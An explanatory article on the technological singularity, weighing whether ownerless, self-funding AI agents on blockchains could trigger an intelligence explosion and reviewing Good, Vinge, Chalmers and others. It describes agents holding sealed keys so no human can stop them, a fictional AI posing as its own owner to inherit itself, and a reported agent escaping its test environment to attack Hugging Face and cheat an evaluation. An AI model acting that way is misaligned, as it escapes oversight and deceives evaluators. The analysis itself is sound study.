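# The technological singularity and autonomous AI life on blockchains

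## The claim that AI life on a network could begin a singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical transition in which technological change, usually driven by machine intelligence, goes beyond what people can predict or control. Many writers expect it to start in research laboratories, with AI systems that help people build better AI systems. Others think it could start with AI programs that run on public computer networks, hold money, pay for their own computing and copy themselves, with no owner who can switch them off.

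The short story *On the Suicide of Zoe* contains the plainest version of this second idea. In a prefatory note, the writer Fangting and the designer Botao Amber Hu place its events on "the precipice of a technological singularity", by which they mean the birth of autonomous life on the blockchain. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep under common rules and that no single operator can alter. The story takes place on the Ethereum blockchain. *Composable Life* (Fangting and Hu, 2023), an edition of the same story for a research programme funded by the Ethereum Foundation, uses "eve" instead of "precipice".

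### Zoe and the five stages

In the story, Zoe is an AI with an address on Ethereum, many human visitors and no owner. One day every transaction to the address fails, which should be impossible on a permanent record. Investigators rebuild Zoe more than twenty times from the recorded history of its interactions, and each rebuilt Zoe ends its own existence again. The story closes with a news item from 2063 reporting that human society now accepts such beings as a form of life.

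The plot is set against a future history in five stages. In the "pre-symbiotic" stage, people share the blockchain with a few AI programs that do simple jobs, mainly trading to profit from small price gaps. In the "symbiotic" stage, people wear headsets that record their lives, and the recordings feed one large "Foundation Model" on which all the AI programs run. The programs now buy large amounts of computing power and storage, but humans still control the programs' wallets, the cryptographic keys that give access to their funds.

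The turning point is the "divergence" stage, when people lose control of some wallets because the owners die or lose their keys while the programs keep running. A small portion of these programs earn enough to cover their fees and can replicate. They are called Onchain Artificial Life, or OALife. In the "pre-emergence" stage, OALife multiplies and uses more and more of the blockchain's resources. People respond with a technical standard, ERC-42424, which requires every AI program to have a human owner and to pass to a named person or to the community when that owner can no longer act. In the last stage, "emergence", the public begins to see OALife as a species.

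In this history, intelligence rises mostly in the second stage, when human data feed the shared model and every program still has an owner. The ownerless programs then gain independence, numbers and legal standing. The only link between being ownerless and becoming more capable is one character's remark that life without a set purpose evolves faster. Hu and Fangting (2025) write in *Composable Life*, their own account of the project, that Zoe's intelligence reaches a "singularity point" and finds a way to die that may exceed the mathematics humans have by then, but they give no mechanism for the leap. The main change in the story is to the definition of life, and readers have to imagine most of any runaway growth in capability themselves.

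All this is speculative design, explicitly labelled as such. Its creators submitted ERC-42424 to Ethereum's real standards process as a kind of performance art, and they describe the rule as a vain attempt to hold back something inevitable. A sequel, *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), plays out a contest between people who write the ownership rule and attackers who get round it, with language models helping both sides. The contest ends with an AI program that buys identity credentials, poses as its own human owner and inherits itself. This is useful evidence about loopholes in a rule, but not about how likely such programs are.

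Scientists and engineers have made similar claims in earnest, though. *Emergent Bioanalogous Properties of Blockchain-based Distributed Systems* (Abramov, Bebell and Mojzsis, 2021), published in an origins-of-life journal, treats blockchains as living systems in which general AI might direct its own evolution, improve rapidly and exceed human intelligence. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, computer scientists Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems able to fund and extend their own operation are a near-term possibility, and they want regulators to prepare. Engineers have also released code intended to create such systems, including Conway Research's *Automaton*, a program that stops when its balance reaches zero.

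### Agents, blockchains, smart contracts and wallets

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools. It can browse the web, write and run code, and use other software. A person or company normally supplies the agent's accounts, computing power and money, so they can easily stop it by shutting down the process or cancelling its passwords.

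The *blockchain* entry from NIST, the US standards institute, defines a blockchain as a distributed ledger of cryptographically signed transactions grouped into blocks. Each block is cryptographically linked to the one before it. Altering an old entry breaks the link, and the other computers, which hold their own copies, can detect the change.

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain and run by the computers that maintain the chain. According to Ethereum's developer guide, *Introduction to smart contracts*, a contract has its own address and can hold a balance, no user controls it, and by default nobody can delete it. A contract need not contain any AI, though these properties make it sound a little like autonomous life. Most contracts follow fixed rules when a transaction calls them and otherwise do nothing.

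A wallet consists of the cryptographic keys that control funds on a blockchain. Whoever or whatever holds the keys can spend the funds. A bank identifies its customers, but the computers that maintain a blockchain check only that the signature on a payment matches the key, and a program can produce a valid signature as well as a person can.

Suppose an agent sells short market reports for 50 cents each. A customer sends the price in digital currency to the agent's address, and the network records the payment. The agent's software reads the record, uses a language model to write the report and sends it to the customer. On an ordinary day the agent sells twenty reports and takes in 10 dollars. The model costs 30 cents a report, or 6 dollars, and transaction fees and failed attempts cost another 5 cents a report, or 1 dollar. Renting a server costs 2 dollars a day. The software pays the hosting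 company by signing a transaction with its key, and the network moves the money. After these costs, 1 dollar of the day's income remains in the wallet.

That dollar belongs to whoever has the key. If the person who launched the agent kept a copy, they can empty the wallet at any time. If the key exists only where the agent can use it, for instance inside a trusted execution environment (a sealed area of a processor meant to hide its contents even from the machine's owner), only the agent can spend the money. It can then keep selling reports after the person dies, for as long as customers pay and the hosting company keeps the server on. If sales stop, the agent stalls. Hu and Fangting call this bankruptcy rather than death, since anyone could set the agent going again by sending money to its address, even decades later. In this example, restarting it would also require a host that still has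 the agent's files, because the blockchain holds the money and the record of payments while the language model runs on ordinary rented machines.

### Four steps

The claim that such programs could begin a singularity comes apart into four steps:

1. An AI program can keep itself running without an owner.
2. Such programs copy themselves and vary, so that selection acts on them.
3. This process raises their capability at a rate that feeds on itself.
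4. The resulting change is sharp, and people cannot reverse it.

The full claim requires all four steps to hold, so their probabilities multiply. If each step has a 70 per cent chance, given the steps before it, the full claim has about a 24 per cent chance. These figures are illustrative, but they show why the singularity can remain improbable even when there is strong evidence for self-funding programs.

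Start with a program that keeps itself running and goes no further. Qu and colleagues sort agents into four levels of independence, and their second level is exactly this case. The agent controls its own funds and breaks even:

$$E[R] \geq C$$

The left side is the revenue the agent can expect over some period, and $C$ is everything it spends in that time on model calls, outside tools, server rental, transaction fees and failed attempts. The report-seller passes this test with a dollar a day to spare, but a hosting company can end it by closing one account, however much money it holds. Even the ingredients of self-maintenance are found in separate systems. In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki (2026) built an agent on a test version of the Solana blockchain. The agent's small neural network, of 416 weights, is derived from its private key, and the protocol charges the agent a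 running cost at every cycle. But its weights never change, it does not reproduce, and the operator of the host machine can halt it.

At the third level of the scheme, the agent stops depending on one host by renting new servers and starting copies there. The lineage persists if new copies appear faster than others can remove them, which Qu and colleagues write as $\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$. Copying does not lead to selection if the copies are identical. Selection also depends on how the copies hold their money. Qu and colleagues describe arrangements in which every copy has its own wallet, all copies share one, or each copy pays a kind of tax to the developer. With a shared wallet, the successful copies subsidise the failures, so a bad variant need not go bankrupt. The developer can also drain the common fund. Qu and colleagues expect the shared and taxed versions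 to come first because developers profit from them, so a human would probably still have some hold on the money in the early lineages.

The next question is whether capability rises as the copies vary and compete. If starting a copy of the report-seller costs 30 dollars, and every copy saves that much in 30 days as the original does, the population doubles each month and passes 4,000 within a year. Growth is fast, but the doubling time never shortens and the last copy is no more capable than the first. This calculation also assumes unlimited customers. If two agents have to share the original twenty sales, each takes in 5 dollars and spends 5.50, so both eventually run out of money.

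Selection could even reduce capability. Suppose one copy switches to a weaker model that costs 20 cents a report, and customers don't notice. Its surplus rises from 1 dollar a day to 3, so it can afford a copy every 10 days instead of every 30, and its descendants soon outnumber the rest. Selection here favours profit per report, so a more capable agent wins only where the extra capability earns more than it costs. That may well be true of some markets, but it plainly isn't true of all.

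Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami have already built a small example of copying without this kind of improvement. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes a contract that they ran on an Ethereum test network in 2022, hoping it would be a first step towards agents that live for themselves and not as tools for humans. According to Suzuki's summary, the contract pays for its copies by selling digital collectibles of its evolving form, and which forms do well depends on what people buy. Buyers' taste can steer such a lineage indefinitely without making it better at solving problems, let alone at improving itself.

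At the fourth and highest level in the scheme of Qu and colleagues, the agent proposes changes to its own code and strategies, tests them and installs the ones that work. The definition requires only that the agent maintain its performance as conditions change, although this level sounds the closest to a singularity. An agent could meet that requirement by patching itself each time a website changes its rules, without becoming more capable than it was at launch. Its capability would compound only if each improvement made the next one easier or faster to find, and neither self-funding nor copying guarantees that.

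For AI life on a network to begin a singularity, the change it causes must be both sharp and irreversible. Even if the agents began improving themselves, the change could be slow, if each round of improvement takes months of costly computing, or it could run into a limit. It could also be fast but leave people able to respond, since the agents need servers, electricity and customers, and humans control much of each.

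Irreversibility does not depend on rising intelligence. Hu and Fangting compare ownerless agents with feral animals, domesticated species that have established themselves outside human control. Free-ranging cats kill an estimated 1.3 to 4.0 billion birds a year in the United States, using abilities that cats already had. Agents that merely persist and copy themselves could likewise become a lasting nuisance, or something much worse, without any singularity. Conversely, a company whose AI systems help design their successors could set off a feedback loop in capability without ownerless agents or a blockchain. Evidence that AI can speed up AI research therefore supports the general idea of a singularity much more directly than it supports the version that begins with Zoe.

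## What "singularity" has meant

Writers have used "singularity" for a steady acceleration of technology, for a point past which nobody can forecast, and for a chain reaction in which machines build better machines. Mathematicians also use it for a quantity that reaches infinity in a finite time. Whether AI programs on a blockchain could start a singularity depends a good deal on which meaning the writer intends.

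### From von Neumann to Vinge

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technological change is in an obituary of John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and modern computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

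The sentence does not mention intelligent machines. Ulam did not date the conversation. He also did not put the phrase in quotation marks, so the wording may be his rather than von Neumann's. Both men would have known "essential singularity" as a mathematical term. The function $1/z$ has a *pole* at zero, which means that its magnitude grows without limit, in a regular way, as $z$ approaches zero from any direction. The function $e^{1/z}$ has an *essential singularity* there. It grows without limit if $z$ approaches zero through positive numbers, approaches zero if $z$ does so through negative numbers, and never settles on some other paths. If Ulam chose "essential" with care, he was describing a point where the approach gives no guide to what happens. But he may have meant only "fundamental", and one remembered sentence is too little evidence for a firm conclusion.

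In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent" machine that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design even better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and did not use the word "singularity." He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

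Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, linked the word "singularity" to machines. In a 2001 interview reprinted in SF Dictionary's *Singularity* entry, he dates his first use of "technological singularity" to a panel in 1982. His first printed version was a short column in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, which Vinge, in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, calls his "first in-print fling" at the subject. In the column, he compares the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, which nobody can see into. He was worried partly as a writer, because he thought a story set more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

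Ten years later, at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre, Vinge (1993) gave the idea its standard form in *Technological Singularity*. Vinge took von Neumann to mean a great deal of ordinary progress, whereas he himself saw the creation of minds superior to ours as the essence of the singularity. Without such minds, he thought, people would never properly absorb the glut of technical riches.

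### Three versions and their conflicts

In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted talk of a singularity into three schools. He gave each a fairly modest core claim and a more ambitious strong claim. He also credited Vinge with coining the word, although Ulam had used it in print 25 years before Vinge's *Omni* column.

The core claim of *accelerating change* is that technology helps to produce more technology, so people underestimate future change when they expect about as much as they have already lived through. The strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when it will pass a given threshold. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicts human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and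 computers around 2045, and his later book *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) repeats both dates. The economist John Quiggin reviewed the first book when it appeared, and *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) reprints the review. It identifies Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, as the key to the argument.

The *prediction horizon*, which Yudkowsky calls the "Event Horizon", is Vinge's version of the singularity. It holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, so a future shaped by better minds would differ from ours in kind. The strong form claims that nobody can predict anything about that future. You would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move, and by the same reasoning you would have to be superhuman to know what a superhuman mind will do.

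The *intelligence explosion* is the version Good proposed and Yudkowsky favors. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Capability would then rise very fast until it reached physical limits, though not necessarily along a smooth exponential curve.

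Yudkowsky's point is that the three core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. The clash between the predictable curve and the unpredictable horizon is the easiest to see. A quantity that grows exponentially has a constant doubling time:

$$x(t) = x_0 \, 2^{t/T}$$

If $T$ is two years, $x$ rises about a thousandfold in twenty years and another thousandfold in the next twenty. Apart from the scale, the curve looks the same from every point, so no date on it is special. A forecaster has to choose a threshold to get a date. Kurzweil chose 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He would have named an earlier year if his threshold had been a million.

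If the smooth curve is the essence of the singularity, the year after the threshold is as easy to forecast as the year before it, and the horizon Vinge described, past which prediction fails, never arrives. If that horizon is the essence, the curve is a guide only as far as the horizon, and anyone who extends Moore's law past superhuman AI to describe 2099 is claiming to see beyond it. A person who holds the second view can consistently use the curve to estimate when the horizon will come, as long as they forecast nothing after it. Vinge did roughly that in 1993, when he took his dates from the trend in hardware.

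The horizon is also less absolute than the strong version of the idea implies. Someone who can't predict Deep Blue's next move can still predict that it would beat them at chess. Vinge distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a mind like ours running much faster, from "strong" superhumanity, a mind of a better kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. It probably wouldn't, and people may be just as unable to reach the insights of a strongly superhuman mind. With a weakly superhuman one, forecasters would at least be dealing with a familiar kind of mind.

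The intelligence explosion conflicts with the other two meanings. If machines shorten each round of improvement, extrapolating from the human pace will underestimate the speed of progress. And the claim that these improvements end in superintelligence, close to physical limits, is itself a forecast of what lies past the horizon.

Ownerless AI agents on a blockchain could start only one of the three versions of the singularity, the intelligence explosion. An explosion needs a trigger, and self-improving agents could in principle provide one. Accelerating change has no starting event, so such agents would be one more development in a long trend. Vinge's version depends on whether a mind exceeds ours, regardless of who owns it.

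### Infinity on a date

In the mathematical sense, a singularity in a growth curve is a finite date at which the formula gives infinity. In the best-known example, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot's *Doomsday* (1960) fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population estimates and found that it went to infinity in late 2026. The paper's full title gives the date as Friday, 13 November.

Their model starts from the growth rate per head. If that rate is constant, the population grows exponentially. Biologists usually assume that it falls as numbers rise, since crowded animals compete for food, and this gives an S-shaped curve that levels off. Von Foerster and his co-authors, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, assumed the opposite for any species that communicates well. Its members can form coalitions, until the whole population is in effect a single player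 in a game against nature. Extra people make the coalition more effective, so growth per head goes up with numbers:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = a_0 N^{1+1/k} \quad\Rightarrow\quad N = \frac{K}{(t_0 - t)^k}$$

Here $N$ is the population, $a_0$, $k$ and $K$ are constants, and $t_0$ is the date at which the denominator reaches zero. The fit to 24 estimates, the latest from 1958, gave $k = 0.99$, $K$ = 179 billion and $t_0 = 2026.87$, plus or minus 5.5 years. Because $k$ is close to 1, the population doubles each time the remaining time halves. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so the next doubling would take about 33 years, the one after that about 17, and the one after that about 8. Infinitely many doublings would occur before $t_0$, which cannot happen with exponential growth at any rate.

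For three decades the formula did well. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that in 1994, halfway to doomsday, the real population was slightly ahead of the prediction. It later fell far behind. For November 2025, one year before doomsday, the formula gives 179 billion people, but the true figure is a little over 8 billion. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the population should by then have been doubling every six months. The formula's margin of error technically allows a date as late as 2032, but the population can no longer return to the predicted curve.

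The biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. Cohen added that the exact day was a joke, as 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Von Foerster and his co-authors probably did not expect doomsday at all. They cheerfully ran the curve backwards and found that the first human being lived 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. They also proposed a "peoplo-stat", a social control that would keep births equal to deaths. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, takes this idea of self-regulation to be what von Foerster cared about.

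No real population can be infinite, so something outside the equation must break the pattern before a date like this. The equation's typical error over two thousand years was only about 7 per cent, but that close fit did not indicate that the curve would fail within about 35 years. Anyone who fits a similar curve to AI faces the same difficulty. The parallel has still attracted writers on AI, including the blogger Scott Alexander, whose essay the SSC Podcast (2019) released as a recording. In the old loop, more people had more ideas, and better technology then supported more people. The loop broke when parents had fewer children as they grew richer. Alexander suggests that it might close again if AI systems could do research, because money could then buy more researchers directly.

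### Networks that "wake up"

Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks and their users might "wake up" as one superhuman entity. A person's interface with a computer might become so close that the user counts as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. The first three depend on better hardware, which is why Vinge was willing to put dates on them.

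The second route sounds like AI life on a blockchain, except that it combines the machines with their users. Vinge classed it as "intelligence amplification" rather than AI. He wanted researchers to treat a working group on a local network as a "combination organism", with rules of order that keep its attention on the task and people's egos out of it. On a larger scale he pointed to the Internet, which he thought was progressing faster than anything else on his list, and he took its anarchy as evidence of its potential. The biologist Lynn Margulis had pictured the biosphere as a data processor, and Vinge saw the Internet as a similar processor running a million times faster, with millions of human beings as its intelligent parts.

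Vinge didn't explain how a network would wake up, or how anyone could tell that it had. Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, has tried to supply a mechanism. Since the 1990s he has described a "global brain", the network of all people and the technology that connects them. In a 1996 proposal, he and Johan Bollen suggested that links between web pages should strengthen when people follow them often and fade when they don't, much as connections between neurons do. The web would then learn from its users without anyone directing it. In *Return to Eden?*, a 2015 essay, Heylighen accepts that an explosion of intelligence may happen but expects it to spread across people and machines rather than collect in a single AI system.

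Vinge imagined a sudden and possibly alarming awakening, whereas Heylighen describes a gradual process that is already under way and mostly welcome. In both accounts, the network as a whole becomes intelligent, but people are part of it and it would lose most of its intelligence without them.

Many separate agents living on a network are a different case. Each has its own wallet, and the network is its habitat, not its body. The agents compete for customers, and one agent's gain may bankrupt another. In von Foerster's model, growth per head rises with numbers only among members that communicate well enough to act as one player. He expected it to fall among members that merely compete. Two report-selling agents that split twenty customers are competing, and a thousand of them would be no closer to forming a mind. A blockchain helps agents trade by letting them pay one another and agree on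 who has paid, but trading doesn't automatically make them think together.

The two pictures could still converge if agents specialised, bought each other's services and pooled what they learned. The group might then solve problems that no single member could, as a company does. The "symbiotic" stage in the story of Zoe, in which a shared model draws on human lives, comes close to Vinge's second route.

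### The forecasts in late 2026

Good's forecast was the first to fail, because the twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. Vinge wrote in a 1993 paper that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. *The Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a copy of the same paper with its abstract, also gives a tighter forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023.

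The wider window has four years left, and it looks much less fanciful than it did for most of its history. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its Astra model solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Some of that work is plainly superhuman. But Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to *drive* progress, and according to the same article, people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing. Vinge also wrote that if the singularity failed to happen, hardware would level off early in this century because nobody could automate the design work needed to improve it, and no superhuman intelligence would ever emerge. AI companies are now automating parts of their own research, so that outcome looks less likely than it once did.

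Kurzweil's dates, 2029 and 2045, are still in the future. According to *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian report published by itmania.hu in September 2026, he stands by both and expects human intelligence to grow as much as a millionfold through a merger with machines. Quiggin's subtitle, "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away", is a fair joke about some forecasters. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected the hardware for human-level AI before 2010 and later put human-level AI at 2040. The joke is less fair to Kurzweil, whose 2045 date was forty years away when he published it and is now nineteen years away. His forecast of human-level AI by 2029 will be tested first, but its success would not settle much about 2045, since the merger might not follow.

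### How AI leaders use the word

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has used "singularity" more than any other AI executive, and not always to mean the same thing. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", he wrote that the takeoff had started and that daily life was less strange than people had expected. Fortune (2025) took this as siding with those who expect AI to improve itself slowly, and noted that Altman was not yet talking about fully automated self-improvement. In July 2026 he went further and told an interviewer, "We are now, like, in the singularity." By December he had stepped back to saying that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity", as quoted in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026).

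The July claim that we are in the singularity and the December claim that we are on the eve of it seem to use the word in different senses. "The Gentle Singularity" uses it for a gradual period that has already begun. In December, Altman was talking about full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human input, and he treated it as a deliberate step that nobody has yet taken. He also wanted governments to limit how far AI outstrips people, so that people can still understand and predict the future. Vinge's horizon is the point past which they no longer can, and Altman hopes not to cross it.

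Others vary just as much. Elon Musk has said since January 2026 that we are in the singularity, and in July his stated reason was that AI is already superhuman at many things. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says we are in its "foothills". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers to speak of "the AI exponential", a term for accelerating change. The founders of the payments company Stripe told shareholders that they date the singularity from 1 January 2026. *The silicon god delusion* reproduces the passage, in which they explain that they mean a large bend in long-run trends, such as a jump in the number of new firms. Anyone can check such a claim against business statistics, but it is far more modest than predicting the end of human affairs as we know them.

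Journalists blend the senses too. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributes to Kurzweil the idea of an unmistakable break after which progress becomes impossible to predict. That idea is Vinge's, whereas Kurzweil is known for making predictions. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all lead companies that sell AI, so their announcements are weak evidence that any version of the singularity has arrived. Some academics have flatly disagreed. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) reports their view that we are not, because AI cannot yet learn while in use or make itself smarter.

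Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, proposed a test closer to the blockchain version. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Jackson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escape would be only one part of a singularity. The AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself, and this one was pursuing a task that people had given it until OpenAI shut it down. Good and Vinge did not include self-support in their definitions, so a superhuman machine would satisfy both even if a company ran it on its own servers and paid for the electricity. Vinge did think that such a machine would not remain a tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, but he thought its independence would follow from its superior intelligence. In the story of Zoe, the programs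 become independent first, and any superhuman intelligence would have to come later.

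## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion takes up only three sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In numbered steps, it goes like this:

1. Someone builds a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine is better than any person at designing machines, and can design one better than itself.
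4. The new machine is a better designer still, so the process repeats and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

The third step doesn't follow from the first two, which establish only that the machine designs better than a person. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, David Chalmers (2010) fills the gap by pointing out that people designed the first machine, so a better designer should be able to design a better one. That is plausible, though a better designer might only produce an equally capable machine for less money. Good also compares the machine with "any man however clever", meaning one person at a time, whereas thousands of people with a great deal of equipment build AI. A machine could be better than each of them at design without being better than all of them working together.

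### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that critics could say exactly which step they reject. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
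3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is much slower than most people imagine when they hear "explosion".

Each premise also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers kept the definition narrow because the conclusion would be trivial if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity. He admits that the line between a defeater and a lack of capacity is blurred, since a shortage of resources could count as either.

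Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational. People may decide not to build AI+, or an AI+ may see that creating a successor is not in its interests. One reply is that a single AI+ that strongly wanted to build successors would be enough. Chalmers thinks this may well be right if that AI+ comes first, but if others come before it, they might restrain it.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster. John Lucas, Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus had argued that human thought is not ordinary computation. Chalmers replies that an artificial system need not be an ordinary computer either. John Searle and Ned Block had argued that a perfect imitation of a person might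 have no real mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. That now looks too cautious, and the first premise is probably the safest of the three.

The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an *extendible method*, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to make more intelligent ones. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at reproducing does not produce more intelligent children. Similarly, past a certain point, copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent. Machine learning looks more extendible, because engineers can improve the algorithm or train for longer.

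But today's language models learn largely from human writing, so the method might stall near the level of the people who wrote it. Go, an example Eliezer Yudkowsky uses in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), shows that a program can surpass people without learning from human examples. AlphaGo started from a large store of human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself and was far beyond human players in three days. The rules of Go settle who has won, however, so a program can produce as much reliable practice as it needs. It is much harder to tell whether a new AI design is any good, because someone may have to train the system to find out.

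The third premise takes the most work. Chalmers supports it with the *proportionality thesis*, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Let $G_0$ be the intelligence of the designers and suppose the first AI+ exceeds it by a factor $\delta$. If every generation improves on its maker by at least the same factor, then after $n$ generations:

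$$G_n \geq \delta^n G_0$$

With gains of 10 per cent, $\delta$ is 1.1 and intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. The thesis only has to hold long enough to reach AI++.

The result is different if the gains shrink. Chalmers considers a series in which a 10 per cent gain leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on. Even after infinitely many generations, such a series never gets more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. If the gains shrink more slowly (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 per cent and so on), there is no ceiling, but a hundredfold increase takes about 60 billion billion generations. Each machine designs a better one in all three cases, but only the first case, in which the gains don't shrink, is an explosion.

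### Is there one quantity to raise?

The whole argument assumes that intelligence is something a system can have more or less of. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) deny that any single scale can measure it. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. To rank systems by this definition, someone has to decide how much each goal and environment counts, and equally reasonable choices give very different rankings. An AI system may be superhuman at one task and fail at another that a child finds easy. If no single scale exists, intelligence can't be plotted as one quantity rising over time.

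François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made a stronger claim in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". In the passages Yudkowsky quotes, Chollet writes that there is "no such thing as 'general' intelligence". He appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats chance on average across all possible problems. He argues that an octopus is good at being an octopus, and that a human brain in an octopus's body might not last more than a few days.

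Yudkowsky's answer is that we don't live among all possible problems. Take a coin that may be biased. One predictor always gives heads a 73 per cent chance, and does perfectly if that happens to be the bias. A second uses Laplace's rule of succession. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it gives the next head a probability of

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

The second predictor starts at 50 per cent and learns the coin's bias, so after a few hundred tosses it does almost as well as the first predictor on the first predictor's own coin, and far better on most others. A person does better still, because they can also notice when heads and tails alternate. None of the three beats chance on a truly random sequence, but in a world with patterns, the person is the most general and the first predictor the least. People are more general than octopuses in the same sense, because they can work in places octopuses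 can't, such as the Moon.

This answers the objection from the theorem, since a theorem about all possible worlds implies little about ours, but it doesn't solve Chilson and Schwitzgebel's problem. Laplace's rule is more general than a fixed guess because it does well nearly everywhere the guess does and in many other places. When two advanced systems have different strengths and weaknesses, neither may be more general than the other in this sense.

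Chalmers gives a better reply by dropping intelligence from the argument. He needs only some capacity $G$ such that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with still more of it, and a capacity $H$ that people care about and that rises when $G$ rises far enough. $G$ might be programming ability and $H$ some kind of scientific reasoning. If both conditions hold, $G$ explodes and $H$ rises with it, so the argument doesn't require ranking minds on a single scale.

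Anyone who makes this reply has to show that $G$ and $H$ are correlated. Chalmers finds it more plausible that an explosion in design ability would increase scientific ability than that it would increase happiness. He concedes that capacities which are correlated in people may not be correlated in machines. So the argument could succeed for programming and some of the sciences but fail for, say, political judgement. That would still be an enormous event, but not the one Good described, in which machines surpass people at everything.

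The choice of scale also affects how the evidence looks. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) notes that the computing power applied to chess and Go has grown exponentially while Elo ratings have risen only linearly. He describes the same pattern in weather prediction and protein folding. But Elo is a logarithmic scale on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about ten, so a linear rise in chess ratings is an exponential rise in odds. Thorstad invites defenders of the singularity to produce a measure that grows exponentially. Odds would qualify, though nobody has shown that odds at chess measure intelligence.

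His point about hardware is harder to answer. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent. If that is absurd, intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. Steady exponential growth in intelligence would then need hardware, or something else, to grow faster than exponentially.

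### Does design ability rise in proportion?

Chalmers offered very little direct evidence for the proportionality thesis. His main example was Alan Turing. On the scale of all possible minds, Turing's abilities differed only a little from an average person's, yet he helped design a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. Chalmers called the thesis perhaps the most promising place to attack the argument. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), where he answered 26 commentaries, he was mildly disappointed that none of them had focused on it.

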